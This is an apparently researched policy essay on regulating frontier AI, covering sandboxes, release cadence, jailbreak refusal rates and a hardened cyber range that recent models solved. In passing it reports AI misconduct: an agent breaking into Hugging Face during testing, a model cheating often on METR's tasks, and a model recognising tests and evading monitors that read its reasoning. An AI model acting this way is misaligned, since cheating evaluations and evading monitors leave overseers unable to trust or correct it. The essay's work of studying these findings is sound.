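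Fathom also wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent. Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. According to CNA, it would let the government block a model only if there is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, and the department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. A judge would be a check on arbitrary decisions like some the White House has made informally. But the threshold would be a poor basis for general rules, because evaluators would not have to report lesser faults that might reveal a pattern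 across several models.

A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, shows how a law can fail to cover the incident that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, but it covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began during one of OpenAI's tests and involved an unreleased model.

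Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control Congress, but a Republican president can still veto its bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in several areas but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Even if the president signed it in March 2027, most of its testing regime would not start until September 2028.

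## Do the new AI sandboxes cover frontier models?

Several governments have opened or proposed sandboxes for AI, partly to learn how to regulate it. Most of them admit products with a particular use, such as software that ranks job applicants. A frontier model may run inside the product, but the regulator mainly learns about the product.

### How a European sandbox works

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, either its own or one shared with other states. National authorities run the sandboxes. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027.

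Participation is voluntary. A company and the authority agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out how the company will develop and test its AI system for a limited time before putting it on the market. The test can be a simulation or a small trial with real users, and the plan must include safeguards. The authority explains what the law requires, and it can suspend the test if it finds a serious risk that nobody can adequately reduce.

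IAPP says the European sandboxes let companies ignore some rules or follow modified versions of them. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, concludes that the AI Act still applies during the test. Her reading is more convincing, although she admits that the Act's text could be clearer. The Act protects participants from fines if they follow the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, and they would hardly need this protection if its rules did not apply to them.

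Suppose a company uses a sandbox to test software that ranks job applicants. The company follows all the guidance it receives, but the software still ranks women unfairly low. The authority can't fine the company under the AI Act, but a rejected applicant can still sue it for damages. Ahern suggests requiring participants to insure themselves against such claims. Insurance might also improve the evidence, because a company that expects to pay for every fault it reveals has a reason not to look hard for faults.

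At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, the results and the lessons. The bodies that later check whether the product complies with the Act must take the report "positively into account", which may speed up their work. But the report does not certify compliance, and they can still reach a different conclusion.

Article 60 of the Act also allows companies to test high-risk systems on real users outside a sandbox. They need an approved plan and, in most cases, the participants' informed consent. The test can last six months and can be extended once for six more. Ahern expects some well-resourced companies to prefer this route.

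### From exit reports to the law

Starting one year after it opens a sandbox, the national authority must report annually to the European Commission's AI Office and to a board of member states. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, these reports cover good practice, incidents and lessons learned, and are meant to inform possible changes to the rules. The authority must publish each report or a summary.

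This is a better way to turn test results into rules than most financial sandboxes have. The weak point in the European system is access to the exit reports, which contain the details. Under the provisions reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*, the Commission can read a report only if the company agrees, and a report can be published only if both the company and the national authority consent. Companies with embarrassing results are the least likely to agree, so the Commission may see a selection skewed toward good results.

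The EU has already changed the Act without waiting for this evidence. The Regulatory Review reports that only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox when they and Parliament agreed on the Omnibus in May 2026. The Omnibus bases its changes on late technical standards, delays in setting up national authorities and consultations with those affected. These were reasonable grounds for extending deadlines, since it doesn't take a product trial to show that a standard is late. But a sandbox that opens at the new deadline won't have to submit its first annual report until August 2028, and legislators may change the Act again before then.

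### Can a frontier model enter?

The sandboxes are for AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from models. A model becomes part of a system when a developer adds other components, such as a chat window. A chatbot could therefore qualify, but the model behind it doesn't qualify by itself.

The Commission, rather than national authorities, supervises general-purpose models and most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A start-up building a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model would therefore apply to a national sandbox. If OpenAI wanted to test its own new assistant, it would generally need a sandbox run by the Commission's AI Office.

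The Omnibus allows but does not require the AI Office to set up such a sandbox. The Commission originally proposed one from 2028, according to a document on the website of the Council of the European Union, but the final law gives no date. Smaller companies would have priority over most frontier developers, which are very large. The AI Office is also not responsible for some uses, even when one company makes both the model and the system. These include most regulated products, such as medical devices, and safety systems for critical infrastructure.

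A frontier developer would also gain little from taking part. An exit report is most useful to a company whose product needs a conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. A general assistant often needs no such assessment, because its maker does not intend it for a high-risk use. The Commission's draft rules would also limit sandboxes to systems that are not yet on the market. It is unclear whether a chatbot already on sale would qualify when it is about to receive a new model, since the developer might regard it as the same product.

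If the AI Office tested a frontier developer's assistant before release, it could learn a lot by comparing what the model does with what the safeguards let through. But the developer would have to volunteer. The Commission can evaluate models without a developer's consent, though this power mainly applies after release.

### Too few experts and too many approaches

A sandbox needs staff who understand AI, product safety, data protection and discrimination law, and Ahern doubts that every country can find enough of them. In June 2025 she looked for public evidence that the 27 EU states were preparing AI sandboxes, and she classified 26 of them. One had opened a sandbox, five were actively preparing one, and four had announced fairly definite plans. The other 16 had published no detailed plans, although some may have been working in private. Most of the countries with plans had already run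 a financial sandbox, compared with about half of the others. That experience may have helped them, or their governments may be keener on sandboxes in general.

Ahern's other main concern is that national authorities will interpret the Act differently. Companies could then choose the sandbox with the most convenient interpretation. A country that wants to attract AI companies has some reason to be lenient, and a company in a lenient sandbox may look safer on paper than a company in a strict one. Ahern wants the Commission and the board of member states to give common guidance, and the Act requires the Commission to adopt detailed rules to prevent fragmentation.

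Companies may also avoid the sandboxes. They would have to show their trade secrets to officials who may be dealing with their competitors, and an authority that suspends a test must inform the AI Office. As Allen pointed out about finance, a regulator learns nothing from a sandbox about the firms that avoid it.

### Spain's sandbox and its guides

Spain was first. It presented its pilot in 2022 and called for applications in December 2024, according to Ahern. It accepted 12 of 44 projects and opened the tests in April 2025. The projects included tools for credit scoring, checking job applications, transcribing emergency calls, verifying people's ages and detecting incidents in crowds. The data protection and medicines agencies helped run the pilot.

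The organisers chose a wide range of high-risk systems, which is a good way to discover where the Act is hard to apply. If a credit-scoring company and a maker of hospital software both fail to work out what records to keep, the instructions are probably unclear. This sample is less useful for deciding how accurate credit-scoring systems should have to be, because that would require running several of them through the same test.

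Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, published 16 guides based on the pilot in December 2025. They include checklists and explain how to comply with the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, human oversight, data, accuracy and cybersecurity. The guides are not binding and do not change the Act. Still, they let thousands of companies benefit from work done with 12, which a confidential exit report cannot do. They would be stronger evidence for legislators if they also showed how often participants had failed each requirement and how much compliance had cost them.

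### Why the results are hard to compare

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) divides a company's passage through a European sandbox into 29 activities, from initial guidance to monitoring after the company leaves. It also distinguishes two kinds of participation. In the first, the authority gives only legal guidance, such as whether a product counts as high-risk. In the second, technical experts also test the product for properties such as accuracy, bias and resistance to attack. Both can end in an exit report, but only the second produces new measurements.

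Measurements from different sandboxes may not be comparable, because there are many testing tools and few agreed standards. Suppose a chatbot resists 95% of attacks in one country's sandbox, and a different chatbot resists 80% in another's. If the first test used 100 old attacks that every developer knows, and the second used new attacks invented by hired experts, the chatbot with the lower score could easily be the safer one.

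*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes free software that partly solves this problem. It stores results from different tools in one format, along with details of the system, the data and the settings used. An official could then see that the two chatbots had faced different attacks. But the tests themselves would still differ, so authorities would still have to agree on a few that every comparable product must take, as the FDA did with diabetes drugs.

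They tried part of the software in a pilot run by EUSAIR, an EU-funded project preparing for the national sandboxes. An Italian start-up had built an assistant on a large language model to help organisations write data protection assessments in English, French and Italian. Testers ran StrongREJECT, a public set of attacks meant to get past a model's safeguards, and a "non-trivial proportion" succeeded. The start-up added safeguards, and the assistant did better in a second run. The official exit report includes the results in an appendix.

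The repair was useful, but the second run used the same benchmark that had revealed the weakness, so it doesn't show whether the assistant got better at blocking new attacks. The published account also gives no success rates, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was.

Buscemi and colleagues recognise that a company could also make its product look good by leaving out the tests it expects to fail. Their software lists the chosen tests in the report, and they think the authority should be able to require a minimum set. That requirement seems essential if officials are going to use the results to write a rule, because combining reports that all leave out unfavourable tests would make the findings more precise without correcting the bias.

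### Utah and the mental-health chatbots

Utah's AI laboratory is the best-known case of an AI sandbox that may have led to a law. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs it and studies one topic at a time. An agreement with a company may exempt it from a rule or give it time to correct a violation before the state imposes a penalty. The office must report to a legislative committee every year and recommend legislation.

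The office consulted therapists, researchers and companies for its work on mental health, and made its first agreement with ElizaChat, which was developing a wellbeing app for teenagers. In March 2025, less than a year after the office began work, the legislature passed House Bill 452, which requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The law also restricts advertising in conversations and generally bans companies from selling what users tell the chatbot about their health.

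These provisions do not appear to be based on a published trial. The office's work probably influenced the law, since it studied the same subject for the same legislature just before the bill passed. But the evidence seems to have been mostly expert opinion and consultation, and there was little time to test a chatbot on patients and analyse the results. This fits Allen's argument that regulators can learn much of what they need by talking to firms.

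That kind of evidence may have been enough for the provisions in this law. Legislators don't need to know how often chatbots harm people to decide that users should know they are talking to a machine. They would need much better data to decide whether a chatbot may treat teenagers with depression. The law encourages companies to produce some of that data. It offers them a legal defence if, among other things, they test their chatbots before release and regularly afterwards to check that the chatbots pose no greater risk than a human therapist.

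A later agreement could provide stronger evidence. In January 2026 Utah announced that software from Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, without a doctor approving each renewal. Doctors first review 250 renewals in each class of medicine. If they found no errors, the 3/n formula would put the upper limit on the error rate for that class at about 1.2%. A rate that high might be acceptable for a skin cream but not for a blood thinner.

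The trial addresses whether a doctor must approve every renewal, which legislators will have to decide. Its value to them will depend on whether Utah publishes the errors as well as the successes, and whether anyone keeps checking renewals after the first 250.

### Texas, Britain and Congress

Texas opened its own sandbox under a law that took effect in January 2026. The British government proposed an AI Growth Lab in October 2025 that would cover many industries. In the US Congress, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025, which would let companies ask for relief from federal regulations through the White House's science and technology office.

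| Scheme | Relief | Length | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU sandboxes | No fines under the AI Act for companies that follow guidance in good faith | A limited time, set in each plan | An exit report for each company; annual reports by authorities |
| Utah | Exemptions or reduced penalties under state rules | 12 months, with one extension of 12 months, as first enacted | The office reports to legislators every year |
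| Texas | Waivers of some state rules, but not of the AI law's main prohibitions | Up to 36 months | Companies report every quarter; the state agency reports to legislators every year |
| AI Growth Lab (proposal) | Temporary changes to particular rules, or exemptions from them | Limited, but not fixed in the proposal | Not settled in the proposal |
| SANDBOX Act (bill) | Waivers or changes of federal regulations | Two years, renewable up to a total of ten | Companies report harmful incidents within 72 hours; the White House office reports to Congress every year |

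Each proposal suggests a way to make temporary relief permanent. The British government asked whether ministers should be able to quickly turn successful trials into lasting changes, as the Treasury can with its securities sandbox. Under the SANDBOX Act, the White House office would recommend regulations for Congress to repeal or amend.

These schemes would mostly produce evidence for removing rules. A company applies because a rule gets in its way, and the trial shows what happens without it. This is a fair way to find out whether an old rule still serves a purpose. But no company is likely to apply for a waiver to show that it should have a new duty, so legislators who rely on such trials will learn far more about which existing rules are unnecessary than about which new ones are needed.

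### What they can teach about frontier models

Regulators can learn little about frontier models by waiving rules, because few binding rules apply to those models. The SANDBOX Act seems broad enough to include a frontier developer, but there is no federal safety rule for frontier models to waive. Texas's sandbox can't waive California's frontier safety law.

A sandbox can be informative even if it offers no regulatory relief. In 2023 Singapore opened one to find gaps in how people evaluate large language models, and IAPP notes that it aimed at technical rather than regulatory innovation. Google, Anthropic and other model developers took part. Better tests are useful to any regulator, although they don't show how dangerous the next model will be.

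Product sandboxes can still provide some evidence about models, because many products run on the same few. The Italian start-up's testers also compared how well the assistant completed assessments with different models, which helps to separate the model's effect from that of the rest of the product. Sandboxes could do this on a larger scale. Suppose testers try the same attack on 20 products in different countries, ten running on one model and ten on others. If the attack succeeds against nine of the first ten and only two of the rest, the model is a likely cause. That would give the Commission a good reason to evaluate the model itself, though it would not be proof, because companies that chose the same model might also have chosen similar safeguards.

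For this to work, every exit report would have to name the model and its exact version, and the Commission would have to be able to read the reports. The authorities would also have to use at least some of the same tests. None of these changes would require a frontier developer to enter a sandbox.

Sandbox tests would still reveal little about the abilities that worry governments most. Someone testing a recruitment tool has no reason to check whether the underlying model can break into a power company's network, and the tool's safeguards might block the attempt. To test for such abilities, governments still rely mostly on the access that developers voluntarily give CAISI and AISI.

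## What do fast release cycles do to the value of a test?

Most medicines and aircraft designs stay in use for many years, so a regulator can spend a long time testing one and the results will still be relevant. But a frontier model may have a successor within two or three months. Testers may have too little time with the model before release, the developer may change it after the test, and a rule based on the results may take effect when hardly anyone still uses it. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

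### Tests measured in model generations

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra 56 days later, on 3 September. Executive Order 14409 provides for 30 days of government access, which would take up more than half of that interval. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the next version, followed 75 days later, on 17 November. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that leading models held first place for a median of about seven weeks.

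| Test or procedure | Length | In 56-day intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Government access under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | About half |
| One test in the FCA's sandbox | Six months | About 3 |
| FAA rule on drone flights over people, from proposal to publication | About 23 months | About 12 |
| A diabetes drug trial large enough to meet the FDA's stricter limit on heart risk | About two years | About 13 |
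| Type certification of the Boeing 787 | About eight years | About 50 |

The drug trial is only one part of a drug's development, so the whole programme takes longer. The interval between models also depends on what counts as a release. According to Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, OpenAI had already given Sol to "trusted partners" on 26 June. Counted from that date, the interval is 69 days. The AI commentator Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-5.6* that at first only users whom the White House had approved got access.

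CAISI has agreements with five developers. If all of them released models at OpenAI's pace, a new model would arrive every 11 to 15 days on average. With 30 days to test each one, CAISI would be testing two or three at a time. Releases also bunch together. In mid-November 2026, Mowshowitz listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in one weekly post.

This pace is partly the developers' choice. OpenAI said in August that it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. Drug companies release products slowly partly because the law makes them finish their trials first. American and British law doesn't make frontier developers wait, so testers have to fit their work into the developers' schedules.

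### What testers can do in a few weeks

A developer may learn what its model can do only shortly before release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical", the highest level of danger in its safety framework. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from evaluations made over the previous few days. The rollout began 27 days after the announcement. To finish before the rollout, a full 30-day government review would have had to start on 4 August, before OpenAI had reached its own conclusion about the model's hacking skills.

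A few weeks may be enough if a standard test works as planned, but one didn't with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access before release and tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. Buntz reports that Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

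Even so, METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work. A short test can sometimes support a broad conclusion like this even when it can't produce a number. A rule with a numerical limit would need that number, and to get it METR would probably have had to write tasks that were harder to cheat on.

When CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, it first thought the two flaws it had found were useless to attackers, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Only further analysis showed how an attacker could exploit them. If CAISI had stopped after its first analysis, it would have reported two harmless bugs. Because the team attacked the released version, its work did not have to end on launch day.

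### A product that changes after the test

More time for testing before release would not help if the developer then changed the product. OpenAI reports that, on its set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards), Sol refused 59% and Astra refused 91.5%. A government that relied on a test of Sol's safeguards would therefore have greatly underestimated Astra's.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that resistance to jailbreaks got worse during development and that OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. Mowshowitz thinks the adjustment only partly made up for the lost resistance. The system card also reports that the new version showed more signs of evaluation awareness (recognising that it is being tested) and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read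 its reasoning.

Hacking ability has risen more consistently. Irregular, a security company that evaluates models, gave Sol and Astra the same sets of challenges. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, which Irregular calls Elite.

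How long a test result stays useful depends on what it measures. If a model can already carry out an attack, its successor probably can too, although scores sometimes fall, as GPT-6.2's did slightly on some biology tests. Results about safeguards go out of date sooner, because an update can strengthen or weaken the safeguards within weeks.

### The Zero Energy cyber range

AISI published its most striking test result of 2026 on 1 December. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's 32-step cyber range, and AISI had been building harder ranges since then. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences.

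The Zero Energy range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separately managed groups of Windows systems, for corporate work, administration and research. The defences include software that detects attacks on individual machines, protection for internal traffic and a special workstation for administrators. The designers had laid out a route for the attacker in the 32-step range, but deliberately did not do so in Zero Energy.

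Each model started with network access but no login details. Its goal was to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research systems, and AISI gave it no hints. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that an attacker can sometimes use to log in without knowing the password. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

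| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The time of about five hours reported in some headlines is for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50.

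GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on this network are much stronger evidence of reliability than Mythos's three in ten on the earlier range. If the runs were independent, the formula for a clean record puts the upper limit on Astra's failure rate on this network at about 22%.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. "It was solved the first time we used it," AISI wrote, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

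Several features made the range easier to attack than a well-defended company's network. It had no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections for login details because they did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. Unlike most companies' networks, the range was small and had no cloud services or real users. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also reports that the institute had the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't describe what ordinary customers can do.

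AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, larger budgets or human guidance might have improved the models' performance. That is a reasonable claim about the network the models attacked, but it doesn't follow that they could have solved the network AISI meant to build, with the router set up correctly. AISI plans to test the next version from one starting point outside the network and one inside, which should help answer that question.

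The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. His post said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

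### How a test expires

A test of hacking ability may stop being useful within a year. Once every new model completes a range, the success rate can no longer show which is more capable. The success rate on Zero Energy already fails to distinguish the two Astra models, although time and cost still do. By contrast, the FDA could still use its 2008 limits on heart risk a decade later, because a heart attack means the same thing whichever drug the patient is taking.

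Running the tests is cheap. At the median cost, 12 runs by GPT-6 Astra come to about $5,000. They would take about three weeks one after another, but testers can run several at once. The main constraint is the five months it takes to build the tests, about five times the government's maximum window. Testers therefore have to build them from a forecast of models that nobody has seen yet.

AISI has repeatedly underestimated how quickly models' cyber capabilities would grow. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If a cyber range takes five months to build, task length would grow to about 1.5 times its starting value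 over that period at the earlier rate, and to about 2.1 times at the later rate. Models may therefore be able to complete a range by the time it opens, even if it seemed well beyond them when construction began.

Tests that grade difficulty or partial progress can stay useful for longer. Irregular's suite still has Elite challenges that Astra can't solve, and the 32-step range shows how far a model got even when it failed. A speaker in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* criticises simple hacking challenges because a model either finds the hidden text or doesn't, which makes progress hard to measure. Zero Energy has some of the same weakness. Having no planned route makes it more realistic, but it also leaves testers without a fixed list of steps for scoring partial success. Sol failed every time and Astra always succeeded, so the success rates didn't show in advance how close Sol had come.

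An expired test can still show whether a smaller or cheaper model has caught up, and whether a model that anyone can download has reached a level that once worried governments. But the test also becomes less realistic as companies install updates and change their systems. AISI could rebuild the test network to match, but it would then have to retest some old models before comparing new scores with earlier ones.

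### A rule for models that have gone

AISI published the Zero Energy result 89 days after GPT-6 Astra's rollout began and two weeks after the GPT-6.2 system card. AISI had tested Astra before release by other means and may have shared its findings privately. A public rule would take much longer.

Suppose officials had proposed a rule in April 2026, when Mythos completed the 32-step range, and had taken as long to finish it as the FAA took with its rule on drone flights over people. They would publish the final rule in March 2028. At one release every 56 to 75 days, OpenAI alone would have released nine to twelve more models by then.

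If the rule restricted any model that could complete the 32-step range, it would probably cover every frontier model by the time it took effect. GPT-5.5 completed the range soon after Mythos, the first model to do so. Zero Energy is much harder. Legislators might want a rule that broad, but they should choose it deliberately.

By 2028 the same abilities may also be available in models that anyone can download. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that these models lag the frontier by four to six months, and expects them to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027. That date is uncertain, because AISI had earlier cautioned that its measurements of the gap did not predict whether such models would repeat the recent jumps. If Haigh is right, a restriction on new releases would come too late to keep attackers from getting Astra's abilities, though it could still apply to more dangerous successors.

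### Change control plans for frontier models

The change control plans that the FDA approves for medical devices partly address the problem of products that change after testing. A plan for a frontier model might allow updates as long as the model still refuses at least 90% of a secret set of jailbreaks and scores no more than ten points higher on hard hacking challenges. The developer would have to return to the regulator with any update outside those limits.

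Developers already do part of this. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks that had worked in earlier rounds of testing, to check whether old weaknesses had returned. But OpenAI chose the tests and decided what to do about failures. Under an approved plan, the loss of jailbreak resistance in GPT-6.2 could have counted as a failed condition, and OpenAI would then have had to fix it or go back to the regulator.

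Such a plan assumes that a regulator has approved the original product, but no American or British authority approves frontier models. It also assumes that the developer can foresee how the product will change. A maker of lung-scan software knows which scanners hospitals are about to buy, whereas OpenAI discovered less than a month before the rollout how good Astra was at hacking. These plans therefore suit updates within a generation better than new generations.

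Small updates can matter even within a generation. In the MHRA's Airlock, the team behind the NHS summarising tool judged how much replacing a model mattered partly by whether the new one came from the same family. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are from the same family but differed in their safeguards and evaluation awareness.

### Retesting after a set change in capability

Regulators could save time by repeating a full test only when a model is significantly more capable than its predecessor. Similarly, a manufacturer that modifies a certified aircraft mainly has to show that the changed parts comply. Testing models this way assumes that someone can measure how much a model has changed with little effort, and that the measurement captures the differences that matter.

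Sol and Astra would be an easy case, because Irregular's scores on hard challenges more than doubled. GPT-6.2 is a harder case. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports gains over GPT-6 Astra of five to nine percentage points on several tests of professional and scientific work, which might not trigger a retest. The success rate on Zero Energy did not change, but the median cost of a successful attack fell by about 60%, so $10,000 would pay for about 59 attacks instead of 23.

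A trigger would therefore have to include cost, speed and the strength of the safeguards. If the developer measures whether a model has met the trigger, the regulator needs some way to check. On the 737 MAX, for example, key certification engineers did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS.

### Access during training

If testers could study a model while the developer was still training it, they would have more than 30 days to test it and could start building harder tests sooner. The FAA agrees on requirements and a test plan with a manufacturer long before an aircraft carries passengers, and the FDA sees results from small drug trials before larger ones begin. OpenAI has made a start on this kind of early access with what Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded evaluators".

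Early results are useful only if the unfinished model resembles the final one. The nail test on the 787's battery used a preproduction version that differed from the design Boeing certified. Late training can add abilities to a model or change its safeguards, so testers would still have to repeat the most important tests on the release version. They would also have to protect an unreleased model from theft for months instead of weeks. Officials who work alongside a developer for that long may also come to share its point of view, which is Allen's worry about sandboxes.

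Early access shortens the delay before a finding. It does nothing to speed up the rule-making afterwards.

### Rules on process

Rules about how developers work are less likely to go out of date than limits on what a model can do. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement under which developers disclose known risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage those risks, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. These duties don't depend on a test score, so they would still apply after a test became too easy for new models. They resemble the duty to report a medicine's side effects, and Congress's requirement, after the 737 MAX crashes, that aircraft makers disclose safety-critical systems.

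Relying on a good process assumes that it leads to a safe product, or at least reveals an unsafe one in time. The FDA's Precertification pilot could not establish this for medical software. OpenAI's system card reported that GPT-6.2 was more aware of being tested. Disclosing this was useful but did not reduce the model's awareness.

A process rule can also require testing without naming a specific test. A law might require developers to run the hardest suitable tests on a list that a regulator updates every few months. The FAA planned something similar for aircraft batteries after the 787 fires, using issue papers until the general standard was ready. In the United States, each update to a binding list might need public notice and comment, so Congress would have to provide a faster procedure.

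### Findings that recur

Rapid replacement of models does less damage to a test's value if later models produce the same finding. The FDA learned about heart risk from similar evidence on many diabetes drugs, and tests of successive models can add up in the same way. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took GPT-5.5's completion of the 32-step range as a sign that the gains were not limited to one model family. The two Astra models then solved a harder network. Someone who wants to require strict security for all frontier models can rely on this series of results even if nobody still uses Mythos Preview.

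The evidence on safeguards goes back further, to late 2024, when American testers got past those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most attempts. CAISI and AISI found weaknesses in Anthropic's biological filters in 2025, and GAO investigators got past the safeguards of all four chatbots they tested in 2026. No single result shows how weak the next model's safeguards will be, but together the results make it hard to defend a rule that lets a developer rely on safeguards alone.

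This argument depends on published results from similar tests on successive models, which are harder to assemble now that CAISI's reports have halted. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are also not independent samples, because they came from the same company and faced the same misconfigured router. Their 23 successes are therefore weaker evidence about frontier models in general than successes by several companies' models would be. AISI intends to test other developers' models on its ranges.

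Repeated failures to find a danger deserve less trust than repeated findings of one. If ten generations of models have had weak safeguards, the eleventh probably will too unless developers change something. But if ten generations have been unable to carry out an attack, that is poor evidence that the eleventh will be unable to, because developers are working to make each one more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, and the model that OpenAI began rolling out 56 days later succeeded in every run it completed.

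## How much can outsiders infer when training is hidden or poorly understood?

OpenAI had the records of how it trained GPT-6 Astra, but it learned how good the model was at hacking by testing it less than a month before the rollout. Outside testers start with much less information. OpenAI could share some of it, such as its training data and internal test results, but nobody, including OpenAI, can yet predict everything a model will do from such records.

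### Secrecy and lack of understanding

A developer trains a model by adjusting its billions of weights until it gets better at predicting text and then at tasks that earn it a reward. The developer chooses the data and the rewards, and may hide both from testers. But training is also poorly understood, even by developers. Someone who had read all the data still couldn't calculate whether the finished model would delete a hospital's records when a user asked it to tidy the database.

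Aviation has had both problems. Boeing knew how far it had extended MCAS on the 737 MAX, but key FAA engineers did not, and Boeing could have told them. Before the 787's batteries failed, however, neither Boeing nor the FAA had recognised that heat could spread from one cell to all eight in service, so the FAA probably could not have learned this even from every document Boeing had.

Disclosure is still valuable. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 biology questions correctly, but the developer's records show that 60 of the questions, all answered correctly, were in its training data. The model got only 30 of the 40 new questions right, or 75%. Testers can't make this correction without the records. Their own questions may also end up in training data, because the developer can often see them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train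 on evaluation data.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

A model's opacity doesn't by itself make testing useless. The FDA, for example, can approve a drug without a complete explanation of its mechanism if trials show that it works and is safe enough. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still disagree about how it works, and nobody fully understands how general anaesthetics make people unconscious. The FDA also learned that saxagliptin sent more patients to hospital with heart failure without needing to know why.

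Drug trials can show whether a drug works without explaining how, because of their design. Every patient given the drug gets the same molecule, for a stated use. Researchers assign patients to the drug or a placebo at random, so that age, diet and causes nobody has thought of are balanced on average between the two groups. They count outcomes that matter in themselves, such as heart attacks.

Frontier tests have some of these features. Testers can keep the product fixed by using one saved version of the model, though the developer may release a different one. They could also use random assignment, for example by giving a chatbot to half of 200 volunteers and comparing how well the two halves plan an attack. The GAO's test of four chatbots had no such comparison group. Outcomes are harder to measure. Testers can check whether a model recovers a password on a cyber range, but this is only a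 proxy for damage to a real company. A general-purpose model has no stated use, so testers can't draw a representative sample of what people will ask it.

Drug trials have another advantage over tests of frontier models, because a drug can't detect that it is being tested. Patients and doctors know they are in a trial, and their expectations may affect the results, so researchers often hide from both who is getting the placebo. A frontier model may itself detect the test and behave differently.

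### Failures too rare to test

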